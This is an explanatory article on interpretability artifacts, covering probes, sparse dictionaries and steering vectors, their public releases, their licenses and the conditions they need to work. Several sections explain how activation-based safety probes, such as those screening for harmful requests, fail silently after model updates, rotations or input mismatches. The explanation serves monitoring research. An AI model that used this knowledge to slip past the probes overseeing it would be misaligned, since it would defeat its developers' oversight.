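# Interpretability tools released separately from the models they read

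## What probes, sparse dictionaries and steering vectors are, and how they depend on a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, it has produced several tools that read or change the model's internal state while the model runs. Three of these tools consist of files of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses the internal state to predict something, such as whether a user's request is harmful. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, and adding up a few of them at a time approximates the internal state. A steering vector is a single direction that pushes the model towards or away from some behavior.

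Researchers train each probe, sparse dictionary or steering vector on one particular model, called its host model. The result, called an artifact, is a file that people can publish, license or download without the model. It contains none of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Its usefulness to someone who has only the file, or who has the file and a slightly different model, depends on what the numbers in the file refer to.

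### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one token. Its length is the model's width, which is 3,584 numbers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, two of the open models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Mathematically, an activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and "direction" in this literature means a direction in that space.

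Each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result back in, so the list is always the sum of the token's starting list and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and then an MLP sublayer, which works on each token separately. An artifact's hook point is the exact place where it attaches, which can be the stream after a whole layer or the output of one sublayer.

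### What each file contains

A linear probe takes an activation h and computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as the activation, w·h means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products", and b is a single number. If the score reaches a threshold T, the probe flags the input. To find w and b, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled prompts through the host model, records the activations, and fits an ordinary classifier to them. Geometrically, w is a direction and the score measures how far along it the activation lies. Movement at right angles to w leaves the score exactly where it was, as Tsatsos points out.

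The file holds w, b and T. Many probes also need a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate, because their makers rescale the activations before fitting. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B then has 12,290 numbers and takes up about 50 kilobytes, against some 16 gigabytes for the model. At run time the probe takes the host model's activations at its hook point, combines them over the prompt's tokens as in training, and does one multiplication. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a large part of the appeal of probes. That work, done at Google DeepMind, contributed to probes that screen for cyberattack requests in the public Gemini service. Some of the paper's probes are small neural networks rather than linear, but they also turn activations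 into a score and compare it with a threshold.

The usual way to make a sparse dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a pair of functions that take an activation apart and put it back together:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h' = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are large tables of numbers, and b_enc and b_dec are lists. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, far more of them than the activation has entries. The list f gives the amount of each direction to use, and h' is the rebuilt activation. The function σ sets most of f to zero. In the version that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained for Google's open Gemma 2 models, each direction has its own learned cutoff: an amount above the cutoff passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. Training minimizes

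‖h − h'‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)

so λ sets the price of using one more direction. Nobody supplies labels. The hope is that directions which have to earn their place in this way will each match something a person can recognize, and somebody has to look afterwards at the texts that switch on direction 5,017 to work out what, if anything, it stands for. That explanation is not in the tables.

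A dictionary can be a large file. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a dictionary of 16,384 directions takes about 134 million numbers. One with 2²⁰ directions (roughly a million), the largest size that Lieberum and colleagues trained, would take about 8.6 billion at that width, more than the number of weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Dictionaries also take far more compute to train than probes or steering vectors, which gives people a stronger reason to share them. To read a model with a dictionary, a user needs the model's activations and the dictionary's encoder (W_enc, b_enc and the cutoffs). The usual test of a dictionary replaces h with h' and measures how much worse the model then predicts text, so the user must also be able to change the model's activations as it runs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also train a close relative, the transcoder, which takes the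 input of an MLP sublayer and predicts that sublayer's output.

A steering vector v does nothing but write:

h ← h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering vector, and a negative α reverses its direction. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and used the difference as a steering vector. When they added a vector made the same way from the word "weddings" at the best layer of the older model GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of its continuations contained wedding words, up from about 2%.

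Later methods average over many examples. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to act out a trait such as malice and then its opposite, keep the responses that a second model rates as coherent and in character, and subtract the mean activation of one group from that of the other. They also express the strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer, because activations can be many times longer in one model than in another, so the same α could change one model's activations far more than another's. Some users remove a direction instead of adding one. They scale v to length one and replace h with h − (v·h)v, which deletes the part of h that lies along v.

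A steering vector has the smallest file of the three, containing one list of numbers as long as the activation, a layer number and a strength. It requires the most at run time, however, because someone has to change the activations during the computation, usually again for every token the model produces.

### Numbers that belong to one model's coordinates

These files contain numbers, with no description of concepts such as harm, malice or weddings. A probe file gives thousands of weights, which are used to multiply the model's first number by 0.02, its second by −0.11, and so on, before adding the results. The sum is related to harmful requests only if the host model stores relevant information in those positions, and what a model stores in each position can vary a great deal.

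A model update can make a probe misclassify prompts without causing an error. Suppose activations have only two entries, and a probe has w = (1, 0), b = −1 and threshold T = 0. A harmful prompt produces the activation (2, 0), which scores 2 − 1 = +1, so the probe flags it. An update to the model then rotates every activation by 70 degrees counterclockwise. The same prompt now produces (2 cos 70°, 2 sin 70°), about (0.68, 1.88), which scores 0.68 − 1 = −0.32, so the probe misses it. A harmless prompt that used to produce (0, −2), with a score of −1, now produces about (1.88, −0.68) and scores +0.88, so the probe flags it. The probe file still loads without an error because activations still have two entries. The rotation also preserves the distance between the harmful and harmless activations, so the new model can be as good as the old one at telling the prompts apart.

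The other artifacts fail just as quietly. Take a steering vector along (1, 0), the old direction of harm. After the update that direction is (0.34, 0.94), so only about a third of the push goes where its maker intended and most of it goes off at right angles, into whatever the model now keeps there. Or take a toy dictionary whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the labels "harm" and "cooking". Before the update it rebuilds the harmful prompt as two units of harm. Afterwards it finds 0.68 units of harm and 1.88 of cooking. The rebuilt activation is perfect and the description is wrong. (A real dictionary would probably rebuild rotated activations badly as well, which at least gives its user something to notice.)

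An update can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing what the model computes. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix of weights and writes to it through another, so if all those matrices are rotated to match the stream, the changes cancel. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, call the result "an identical function with completely different coordinates". They tested this on a 200-million-parameter model, after simplifying one normalization step that depends slightly on the choice of axes. When they multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that touches the stream, the model's prediction error changed by less than it varies between two training runs with different random seeds.

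They also found that in models trained the ordinary way, the axes are not quite arbitrary, because a few dozen coordinates take on extreme values. They suspect the cause is a quirk of Adam, the standard training algorithm. This doesn't help much with moving a probe, since someone can know that coordinate 912 has large values without knowing what it encodes.

Engineers rotate real models to compress them. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) stores a model's numbers in 4 bits each, which works badly when a few entries are enormous, so it first rotates the residual stream to spread the large values out. The rotation alone leaves the model's output unchanged, and newer compression methods such as *ConQuR* (2026) also rely on rotation. But a probe trained before the rotation would stop working. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction and its randomly rotated copy are nearly at right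 angles (the typical cosine between them is about 1/64), so the old w would measure a direction that has almost nothing to do with harm. Applying the same rotation to w restores every score exactly, at least before the numbers are rounded to 4 bits, but whoever holds the probe has to know that the rotation happened and have a copy of it.

There is no reason to expect models that different companies trained separately to share coordinates. If the widths differ, the software stops with an error. But Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are both 4,096 wide, so a probe for one will run on the other and return a number, with no error to warn the user. Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that even streams of equal width can use different bases, meaning different sets of axes.

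Related models are much closer together than the toy example suggests. Tsatsos compared four base models with two successors trained from each, and found that the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The toy probe would still work after a 35-degree turn, because the harmful prompt would score +0.64 and would fall below the threshold only past 60 degrees. The real probes still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones about as well as before. Other updates affect probes more. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning (further training on new data) often leaves an old probe clearly less accurate.

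### Two ways to say how good a probe is

"Accurate" covers two different measurements here, and they can come apart.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on the threshold T. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

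The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that score at or above T, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that do. Together they make up the probe's operating point, which describes how it performs in use. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a million harmless prompts produce 10,000 false alarms.

Suppose four harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 5, two harmful ones score 4 and 8, and the threshold T is 5.5. The harmful prompt scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.875. The probe catches one of the two harmful prompts and raises no false alarms. Then an update adds 2 to every score. The order is unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.875, and the probe now catches both harmful prompts. But the harmless prompt that scored 5 now scores 7, which raises the false-positive rate from zero to 25%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes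 Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) focuses on this gap between a stable AUROC and changed error rates. On Tsatsos's main test set, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, which suggests the ranking held up but does not by itself show that a threshold chosen on the old model still suits the new one.

### Grades of access

An artifact also needs a model to run on. Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and outsiders can use the model only through an interface the developer controls. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) borrows a three-grade scale from software security testing to describe how much an outsider can see, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale.

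With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. With white-box access, the auditor can also see all the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to any number inside the model would alter the output) and can train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. It may include activations, or only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens.

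Only some forms of grey-box access are enough to use these artifacts. A probe cannot run with black-box access, or with grey-box access that provides only token probabilities. An auditor who receives activations from the right hook point can run a probe or the encoder of a sparse dictionary without having the weights. For steering, the auditor, or the developer on the auditor's behalf, must also be able to change the activations. The 2024 paper describes an arrangement that would allow all of these uses, "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can indirectly run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

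## What has been released, by whom and under which licenses

The biggest public releases of interpretability artifacts are sparse dictionaries for open models. Google and Alibaba released the most extensive ones, each for its own models, and smaller companies, academics and hobbyists have added others. Probes and steering vectors are less often released as packaged files, probably because a researcher can often make a new one faster than they can find and check an old one.

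### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024. It contains dictionaries for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (the labels give the rough number of weights, in billions) and for three layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 if each sparsity setting counts separately, with more than 30 million directions in total, though many of these probably overlap. Earlier dictionaries for modern models mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, which is little help in following a computation from one layer to the next.

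For the project, Lieberum and colleagues used about 15% as much computing power as Google had used to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. (A pebibyte is slightly more than a petabyte, which is a million gigabytes.) They needed this much storage because training a dictionary requires running the host model over billions of tokens and recording an activation for each one. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens fill about 115 terabytes at just one of more than a hundred hook points. Keeping the files for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again, and it let the team try new sparsity settings without recomputing the activations.

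Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million weights to 27 billion, and two versions of each size: the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and the instruction-tuned model, which Google trained further to answer users. Among instruction-tuned models, the original Gemma Scope had covered only three layers of one. McDougall and colleagues first trained dictionaries on the pretrained models, then trained copies of those dictionaries further on chat data, which combined user prompts from public collections with replies written by the Gemma models. Because each chat dictionary began as a copy of one trained on a pretrained model, researchers can compare the two directly.

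Each layer has dictionaries for the residual stream and for both sublayers, along with transcoders. The release also includes some multi-layer tools, such as crosscoders, which are single dictionaries that rebuild the activations of four layers together. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, over thirty times as many as in the largest model they studied. Few users need more than a small part of this. For finding or steering a behavior, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a residual-stream dictionary with about 262,000 directions, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

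### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team announced Qwen-Scope in April 2026 and published a paper on it in May. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang et al., 2026) describes 14 groups of dictionaries for seven open models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Each group has one residual-stream dictionary for every layer of its model, for a total of 544 dictionaries. Six of the models are pretrained models, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is instruction-tuned. On the model card, the page that comes with the files, Qwen says that a pretrained model's dictionaries will usually work for its later versions too, whereas Google made separate dictionaries for later versions of its own models.

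Some of these tools are about as large as the models they read. The wider group for Qwen3-30B-A3B has 131,072 directions at each of 48 layers, where each activation has 2,048 numbers. In total, the group contains about 26 billion numbers, compared with about 30 billion in the model.

Alibaba Cloud reports training Qwen-Scope on 0.5 billion tokens, while each Gemma Scope dictionary was trained on between 4 and 16 billion. Researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, so this difference does not show that the Gemma dictionaries are better. The Qwen tokens came from the models' own pretraining data, which is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the training. *Gemma Scope* has the same limitation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an independent set of dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion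 weights. These dictionaries were trained on a public text collection and also cover the sublayers.

Deng and colleagues want developers to use dictionaries to build models as well as to study them afterwards. In one of their examples, a Qwen3 model answering in English slipped into Chinese. They ranked the dictionary's directions by how strongly each was active, found that direction 6159 represented Chinese text, and removed the stray Chinese by suppressing it. They then added a penalty on such language directions to fine-tuning. This cut unwanted language switching by more than half in most of their tests, while scores on other benchmarks rose or fell slightly.

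### Smaller releases

The interpretability company Goodfire has released dictionaries for two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The dictionary for the 70B model covers only layer 50 and is a single 4.3-gigabyte file, according to the listing for *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*. The model itself takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision.

Goodfire removed about 30% of the directions from the smaller model's dictionary and 3.5% from the larger model's before publishing them. Those figures combine directions for harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crimes, with "dead" directions that never switch on. Goodfire removed the harmful-content directions even though it didn't think that publishing dictionaries for open models of this kind added much risk. Safety researchers may well want those directions.

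Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) was a small project that took about four hours, including the time to collect activations. It covers one layer and used about 50 million tokens, according to the maker of a competing dictionary, *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, which used 200 million. Other dictionaries have a narrow purpose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of its model but was trained only on programming text, with 110 million tokens per layer. *REINS-SAE* contains the dictionaries used in a conference paper on steering models towards refusal.

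### Probes and steering vectors

Labelling the prompts is the hard part of making a probe, so a researcher who shares the prompts and code has shared most of what anyone needs to fit a probe to their own model. The same is true of steering vectors, though some ready-made ones are public. Neuronpedia, a website where people browse and test artifacts, has a section for the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how far a chatbot has drifted from its usual assistant character. The menu on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page lists the Assistant Axis next to natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of artifact that describes activations in words.

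Dictionary releases also supply many steering vectors, because any direction in a dictionary can serve as one. Deng and colleagues steered a model with direction 36398, which represents classical Chinese, and it continued a modern Chinese story in a classical style. They also built a classifier for toxic text without training a new probe, by finding the directions that activate on toxic examples and flagging other texts that activate them. But nobody trained those directions to steer or classify, and McDougall and colleagues still listed whether they work as well as purpose-made vectors among the open problems they published with Gemma Scope 2.

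### Why the files come without the model

People share dictionaries because they are expensive to train, but they leave out the model for mostly practical reasons. Goodfire and Kroonen AI do not own the models they studied. Their users can download those models from the developers, so including a second copy would add 140 gigabytes and a licensing problem. *REINS-SAE* states that its repository contains no base models.

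One model can have hundreds of artifacts, but most users want one or two. Alibaba stores Qwen-Scope as one file per layer. The open-source library SAELens can fetch a single dictionary by name. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page lists the hook point and number of directions for each layer's file.

Separate files can have separate licenses too, and the main releases differ a good deal in how their makers have used that freedom.

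| Release | License on the artifact | License on the host model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | CC-BY-4.0 | Gemma Terms of Use, with a list of banned uses |
| Qwen-Scope | Custom "qwen" license, with banned uses | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3 models) |
| Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary | Llama 3.3 Community License | Llama 3.3 Community License |

Google releases its dictionaries under CC-BY-4.0, a standard Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy, change or sell the work as long as they credit its makers. Its models have stricter terms. Alibaba releases its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that allows any use, but attaches prohibitions to the dictionaries.

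On the model card, Qwen forbids people to use interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also forbids them to generate and spread harmful information, including anything that violates "socialist core values". A violation ends the user's permission automatically, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean. It is unclear whether the rules allow steering for product development, which the paper recommends. Steering interferes with a model by design, and product development is not obviously scientific research. Outside auditors would have more reason to worry, because they sometimes steer a model towards harmful output to test whether it can produce any, and they may do so for a paying client. Alibaba could call that a violation, and the auditor would have little basis for disputing it.

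The card lists the license name as "qwen" and links to a separate license file. The name resembles that of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which accompanied the model Qwen2.5-72B, but the two texts may differ. Under the 2024 agreement, a company needs a separate license for a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users.

### Whether a model's license binds an artifact

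Anyone outside Google who trains a dictionary on Gemma 3 and wants to publish it under CC-BY-4.0 has to work out whether it is a "Model Derivative", because Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to those as well as to Gemma. The dictionary contains none of Gemma's weights, but every number in it was learned from Gemma's activations.

The definition covers modifications of Gemma, and a dictionary is not one. It also covers any other machine learning model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or output to make that model "perform similarly to Gemma". This wording is about distillation, where a developer trains a new chatbot to imitate an old one. Probes and steering vectors do not perform similarly to Gemma, and a dictionary only rebuilds activations that Gemma has already computed. Transcoders come closest to fitting this wording, since they imitate one sublayer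 and a researcher can run them in its place.

But the definition also includes "works based on Gemma", an unexplained phrase that, read broadly, covers all of these artifacts. The publisher would then have to pass on Google's list of banned uses as a binding condition, which CC-BY-4.0 alone does not do. They would also have to include a copy of the agreement and delete the dictionary if Google ended their license. Google's own use of CC-BY-4.0 doesn't settle whether these terms apply to others, because a company can license its own work however it likes.

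Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires anyone who uses Llama or "any outputs or results" of it to create an AI model, and then distributes that model, to begin the model's name with "Llama". The *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* has the same clause. A dictionary is a small neural network trained on a model's activations, which are plausibly "results", so the rule probably applies to dictionaries. Goodfire seems to have cautiously assumed that it does. The name of its dictionary file starts with "Llama", and Goodfire tells users that they accept the Llama license by using the file.

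According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses restrict using any part of the models to train another AI model, "LLM or otherwise". Read literally, this rules out even a 50-kilobyte probe, though Meta presumably meant to target rival chatbots. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed such training with attribution.

Alibaba's 2024 agreement has a clause much like Meta's, except that the maker must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation. The Qwen3 models use Apache 2.0, which requires little beyond keeping the license and its notices with any derivative work. Terms can also differ within one family. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, the largest Qwen3.8 model has a custom license, under which some businesses with more than $50 million in revenue over twelve months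 need a separate agreement. Companies' naming rules also conflict. In its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, Google asks people to keep "gemma" out of the names of their models.

None of these current licenses looks likely to stop someone from publishing an artifact for an open model. Realistically, the most they could do is impose conditions on how it is published, and the Gemma terms impose the heaviest ones. The question matters less for users, because anyone who runs a dictionary on Gemma 3 has already accepted Google's terms by using the model, whatever license the dictionary has.

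### What closed labs publish

Companies with closed models study them with the same tools but rarely release the resulting files. Lieberum and colleagues observed in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained major dictionaries on proprietary models, which made it harder for other researchers to build on the work. OpenAI has published dictionaries for GPT-2, a small model whose weights it released in 2019. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests these dictionaries alongside Google's. Google uses probes to screen Gemini traffic, but its public dictionaries are for Gemma.

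A dictionary for a closed model would be of limited use to the public, who would have no activations to run through it. Releasing it would also reveal the model's width, which can be read from the shape of the tables alone. Public artifacts therefore cover models much less capable than the strongest ones in use. The largest model covered by the releases described here is Llama 3.3 70B.

### Doubts about dictionaries

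When Google DeepMind's interpretability team released dictionaries containing a trillion numbers in total, it said it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hoped the community would find the files useful. McDougall and colleagues are more interested in using dictionaries to debug strange behavior than in designing better ones. They list as an open question how dictionaries compare on practical tasks with simpler methods, including ones that use only a model's outputs.

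Goodfire's criticism goes further. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence about neurons and can study them directly, with no second model in between. An MLP sublayer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and applies a simple function to the result, which produces thousands of numbers, each from one "neuron". For years researchers found that a typical neuron responded to many unrelated things, and they trained dictionaries to separate them. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. In 2023, a project that he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models.

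The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of neurons at any moment. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also replaced neurons' strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neurons.

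These results are good but have some weaknesses. Random text is an easy comparison, because a judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado only has to notice which passages are about Colorado. The descriptions work better for strong activations than for weak ones. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions, and Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis.

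If Goodfire is right, people could share a list of neurons with a sentence about each, instead of a file of billions of numbers. The list would also stay accurate after rotations of the residual stream that make a dictionary unusable, because engineers who rotate the stream also adjust the neurons' input matrix, so each neuron responds exactly as before. Such a list would be less able to replace probes and steering vectors, since they usually work on the residual stream, where a property such as harmfulness can be a direction that no single neuron represents. A description of neuron 5,017 in layer 20 would still be true only of the model in which somebody studied that neuron.

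## What has to match before an artifact works, and how to record it

To get correct results from an artifact, a user has to recreate the conditions under which its maker recorded activations. Software detects activations of the wrong width but almost no other mismatch, because the artifact receives only a table of numbers, with no record of the model, layer or prompt they came from. For example, the quick-start code for SAELens runs a Gemma dictionary on random numbers without an error.

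### The model and its exact version

A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. Most open models are on Hugging Face, a website that stores each model in a repository, or project folder, whose files the developer can replace without renaming it. Each saved state of the repository has a revision hash, a string of letters and digits. Users who request a specific hash always get the same files, while those who give only the name get the newest ones. TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading activations, lets users choose a revision when they load a model, but its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* documentation shows that the setting is empty by default. A developer who uploads corrected weights can therefore change every activation that an existing probe reads, and the probe's users may never find out.

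Artifacts also change while their names stay the same. In one commit to Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, one of the makers "cleaned up" a group of dictionaries and kept only those trained with one particular learning rate. Anyone who had recorded only the repository and path of a removed dictionary would no longer find it in the newest revision.

It is easy to use the wrong variant of the right model. In the Hugging Face discussion *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi described running a dictionary for the pretrained Gemma 2 9B on the instruction-tuned version. According to the file name, about 68 directions should have been active per token. The user's counts averaged about 105, excluding the first token, which had 5,245. These counts included only amounts above 1, so the full numbers could only be higher. A Google researcher replied that this was expected because the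 instruction-tuned model has longer activations, so more directions exceed their cutoffs. The user noticed the problem because the file name included the expected count, whereas a probe with the same problem would just have returned a score.

### The hook point and the layer number

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs most open models, can return the residual stream as a list called hidden_states. Entry 0 is the stream before any layer has run. If layers are also numbered from 0, the output of layer 17 is entry 18, and a user who takes entry 17 gets the output of layer 16. Each layer only adds to the stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and the wrong entry will still give plausible-looking results.

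The model card for *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, a set of dictionaries for an open reasoning model, states this rule. The rule may be wrong for layer 31, the model's last layer and the one used in the card's sample code, because Transformers usually applies a final normalization step before it stores the last entry in hidden_states. Users can also make an off-by-one error with EleutherAI's dictionary library, which can load all of a model's dictionaries in order, starting with one for the embeddings if the set includes it. If the set has no embeddings dictionary, a user who pairs the dictionaries with hidden_states by position will give every dictionary the activations from one layer too early.

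"Layer 9" can mean the stream before or after that layer, even when everyone counts from 0. A popular GPT-2 dictionary on Neuronpedia uses the hook point `blocks.9.hook_resid_pre`, which is the stream before layer 9 and therefore the same as the stream after layer 8. A sublayer's output can also be read before or after normalization. McDougall and colleagues trained their MLP dictionaries on the output after normalization. The activation vectors have the same length before and after that step, so reading from the wrong side raises no error.

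A hook name can also refer to different places in different models. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, in OLMo 2 and similar models, several names that normally refer to the stream before a normalization step instead refer to the stream after attention. The maintainers track this as issue 1317. Their contributor guide, *AGENTS.md*, warns that every minor release of Transformers can break the mapping from hook names to places in a model, which is a good reason to record library versions too.

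### Input scaling and weight preprocessing

Activations can be hundreds of times longer at one layer than at another, so people who train dictionaries usually divide them by a constant c first. The trained dictionary then computes

f = σ(W_enc (h/c) + b_enc)

h' = c · (W_dec f + b_dec)

A user who leaves out c feeds in activations that are c times too large. The maker can prevent this by dividing W_enc by c, and multiplying W_dec and b_dec by c, before publishing the file. McDougall and colleagues did something equivalent, so Gemma Scope 2 needs no scaling, and a user who scales the activations anyway will get wrong results. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* leaves the constant out of the weights and stores it in each file for the user to apply. The card's formula for applying it has an unmatched bracket and ends in an ellipsis.

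The number of active directions helped ShayanShamsi spot a mismatch, but it wouldn't help with the Qwen3.8 dictionaries. They keep the 50 most active directions for every input, so the count stays at about 50 even when the scaling is wrong.

Dictionaries also differ in whether they subtract b_dec from the activation before encoding it. SAELens has one setting for this and another for the type of scaling, and both must match how the maker trained the dictionary.

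The library that loads the model may also change the activations. TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights during loading to make them easier to analyze. One option subtracts the mean from everything that writes to the residual stream, so that the entries of each activation there average zero. In GPT-2 this leaves the output unchanged, because the model's own normalization steps subtract the mean, but it can change a probe's result. Suppose a probe has w = (1, 0, 0), b = −3 and a threshold of 0. The activation (5, 1, 3) scores +2. With its mean of 3 subtracted, it becomes (2, −2, 0) and scores −1, so the probe no longer flags the prompt. Another option, called folding, moves a normalization step's learned scale into the next weight matrix, which changes any activation read between the two.

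TransformerLens used to do both by default. SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that this "may break your SAE", because most makers train dictionaries on unprocessed activations. The example code for Tuned Lens, a tool that turns a middle layer's activations into word predictions, switches folding off for a similar reason. Version 3 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, has a new loader that leaves the weights alone. The old loader is still available with its old defaults, so two people with the same version of the library and the same model can get different activations. With the new loader, users of an artifact that was made with the old defaults have to switch the processing back on.

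### The first token, the chat template and the length of the text

Many models produce enormous values at the first token, whatever that token is. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 97% of the variance in activations at a middle layer lies along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that leaving out the first position reduces this to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same step leaves it at 99.7%, so skipping the first token doesn't work for every model.

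For example, a probe might average its scores over the 20 tokens of a harmful prompt, where the last 19 tokens score +2 each and the first scores −60 because of its extreme values. If the maker skipped the first token, the correct result is +2, but a user who includes it gets (38 − 60)/20 = −1.1. SAELens' guide treats the first token inconsistently, skipping it when counting active directions in one example and including it in the others.

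Chat models add to the problem because their chat templates wrap each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking, and sometimes add a default instruction or today's date. A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt may be reading one of those markers. Without the template, it reads the user's last word or, more likely, a question mark, neither of which it was trained on. Another common mistake is to start the text with two start-of-text tokens, one from the template and one from the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

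Passage length also matters. The GPT-2 dictionary on Neuronpedia has a context size of 128, meaning it was trained on 128-token passages. Researchers who tried dictionaries from the same series on longer passages found that the dictionaries reconstructed activations markedly worse after the first 128 tokens.

### Numerical precision and training text

Numerical precision is usually the mildest problem. Most people run models in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and different chips and attention code round differently. For a probe, these differences mostly affect prompts that score very close to the threshold. Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because they send each token to a few of many sublayers, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which experts it goes to. In half-precision tests of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model,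 the errors in the final scores for possible next tokens had a standard deviation of around 0.002, according to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*.

People may blame rounding for a discrepancy that has another cause. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* points out that small bugs and accumulated rounding errors look the same until somebody measures them. It recommends running both versions of the model at 32-bit precision with the same basic attention code. If they still disagree, rounding is a much less likely explanation.

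A dictionary can meet every condition so far and still do badly on text unlike its training text. The maker of the Qwen3.8 dictionaries trained them on programming text in two stages. The second stage made them worse on the model's written reasoning, raising the loss on the maker's test from 8.5% to 16%. The maker published both sets, so a user interested in reasoning can pick the older one.

### What current records contain

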